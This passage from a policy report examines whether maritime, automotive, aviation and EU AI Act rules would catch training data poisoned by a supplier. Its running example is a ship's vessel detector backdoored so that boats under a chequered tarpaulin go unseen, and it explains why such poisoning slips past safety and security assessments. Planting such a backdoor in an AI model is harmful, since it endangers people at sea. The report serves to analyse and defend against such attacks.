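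The Code has sections on cybersecurity, data management and quality, testing, and software. None of these headings refers to training data, though a flag state could interpret "data quality" to include it. The discussion that led to the Code was at least partly about data that ships generate themselves. IACS's *Data quality and management for the safety of MASS* (2024), a submission to IMO, starts from the large volume of data that autonomous ships produce, such as sensor readings. A supplier's poisoned images, by contrast, corrupt the software during training, before it is installed on a ship.

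### What classification societies check

IACS is the international association of classification societies, the organisations that set technical rules for ships and inspect them. Its position paper on autonomous ships (IACS, 2026) says it contributed definitions and technical advice to several chapters of the MASS Code. IACS also has two sets of cybersecurity requirements for ships ordered since July 2024. UR E26 covers the ship as a whole, and UR E27 covers individual onboard computer systems and equipment.

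These requirements are binding on new ships of the types they cover, but they are meant to keep intruders out of working systems. They address matters such as access control, separate networks, malware and recovery after an attack, but not how a developer chose its training images. A detector with a tarpaulin backdoor contains no malware, and the file on the ship is the one the developer meant to install, so it could pass an inspection for unauthorised changes.

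DNV and some other classification societies also publish guidance on assuring machine-learning systems, and questions about training data fit better there. This guidance is voluntary, but a shipowner can make it binding on the ship company by writing it into the purchase contract.

### Cars and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is an industry specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It treats a dataset much like any other engineered part. Developers identify the data that the vehicle's safety depends on, set requirements for it, check the finished dataset against them, and maintain it afterwards. This process should catch a dataset with too few pictures of pedestrians at night. The specification mainly covers unintended failures, while deliberate attacks fall mainly under a separate vehicle cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Both are voluntary unless a contract or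 regulation requires them.

UN Regulation 155, which new cars must meet for EU type approval, requires carmakers to show how they manage cyber risks from their suppliers. A carmaker could use this as a reason to investigate an annotation firm, but the regulation does not prescribe a way to check training images.

Aviation has gone further in treating quality and tampering together. Under 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), developers should show that their data is complete and representative. They should also be able to identify its origin, trace it through every processing step and protect it from corruption. Separately, they should assess security threats specific to machine learning, which would include poisoning. The guidance is not law, although EASA proposed more formal specifications in late 2025.

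Even a complete trace would not reveal that a dishonest supplier had left out boxes before delivery.

### Between safety and security

A delivery of poisoned data can meet both safety and security standards, because safety standards mostly deal with whether the data represents the conditions in which the system will operate, and security standards mostly with whether an unauthorised person could alter or misuse the system.

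A safety assessor might count the pictures taken at night, in rain and in harbours, and estimate how many boxes are wrong. The 100 poisoned images would be well within the error rate that many buyers accept. A security assessor might check the supplier's signature and the buyer's access controls, and would find both in order. Checking whether the missing boxes have something in common could reveal the poisoning, but neither assessor would necessarily do this.

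The two fields also measure risk differently. Safety engineers usually weight a failure by how often the conditions that cause it occur. Suppose a detector misses a share $m_0$ of ordinary boats and a share $m_t$ of boats with the tarpaulin, and a share $q$ of all boats carry one. Its overall miss rate is

$$(1-q)\,m_0+q\,m_t$$

In an invented example, a detector misses 5% of ordinary boats and 98% of boats carrying the tarpaulin that triggers the backdoor. If one boat in 10,000 carries the tarpaulin, the overall miss rate is 5.01%, only about 0.01 percentage points higher than without the backdoor. But the attacker decides when the tarpaulin appears. If he hangs one on a boat in the ship's path, the miss rate for that encounter is 98%.

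A safety assessment could allow for such a backdoor by reporting the worst miss rate among many kinds of boat and deck cargo as well as the average, though the assessor would have to think of including chequered tarpaulins. A security assessment could treat a supplier with valid access as a possible attacker, and so check the data itself as well as how it was delivered.

### The documents for the 20,000 images

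As of October 2026, the AI Act does not require the ship company to hold any particular document about the images it bought. If its software were a high-risk product under Section A, the company would need, from August 2028, the technical documentation listed on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. The table applies the relevant items and the supplier agreement from Article 25 to the example. The last column is an inference from what each document would contain.

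| Document | What it would contain | Would it expose the 100 images? |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the dataset | Its provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the company obtained and selected it | No, because the supplier can describe the images accurately and leave out the sabotage |
| Labelling procedure | Which vessels need a box and how annotators draw it | Only if someone compares the boxes with the rules |
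| Data-cleaning methods | For example, how the company looks for outliers | Perhaps, if the method can find missing boxes |
| Test logs and signed reports | The detector's accuracy on test images | Very unlikely, because few or none of the test images would show the tarpaulin with a correct box |
| Cybersecurity measures | Whatever the company does against poisoning | Only if the measures include checking the images and boxes |
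| Agreement with the supplier | Information and access the company can demand | Not by itself, but it could give the company a right to the original files |

No document on the list would expose the poisoned images unless somebody also examined the images. The law could still lead to such an examination, because a company that has to describe its measures against poisoning may decide to relabel a sample of the bought images, which would probably reveal some of the missing boxes. But a company could also fill that part of the file with a paragraph on passwords and encryption. Which of these an assessor would accept depends largely on the delayed standards.

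Small companies can use a simplified documentation form, which the Commission still has to draw up. The ship company may well qualify. The form would save it work, but would be less useful if it left out the details a buyer needs to check a supplier's account of the data, such as the dates, places and cameras.

The documents could be more useful after a collision, when an investigator could use them to find out which supplier provided which images and what rules the annotators had followed. But Annex IV requires only a description of the training data, not the data itself, so the company should also keep an unaltered copy of the data.
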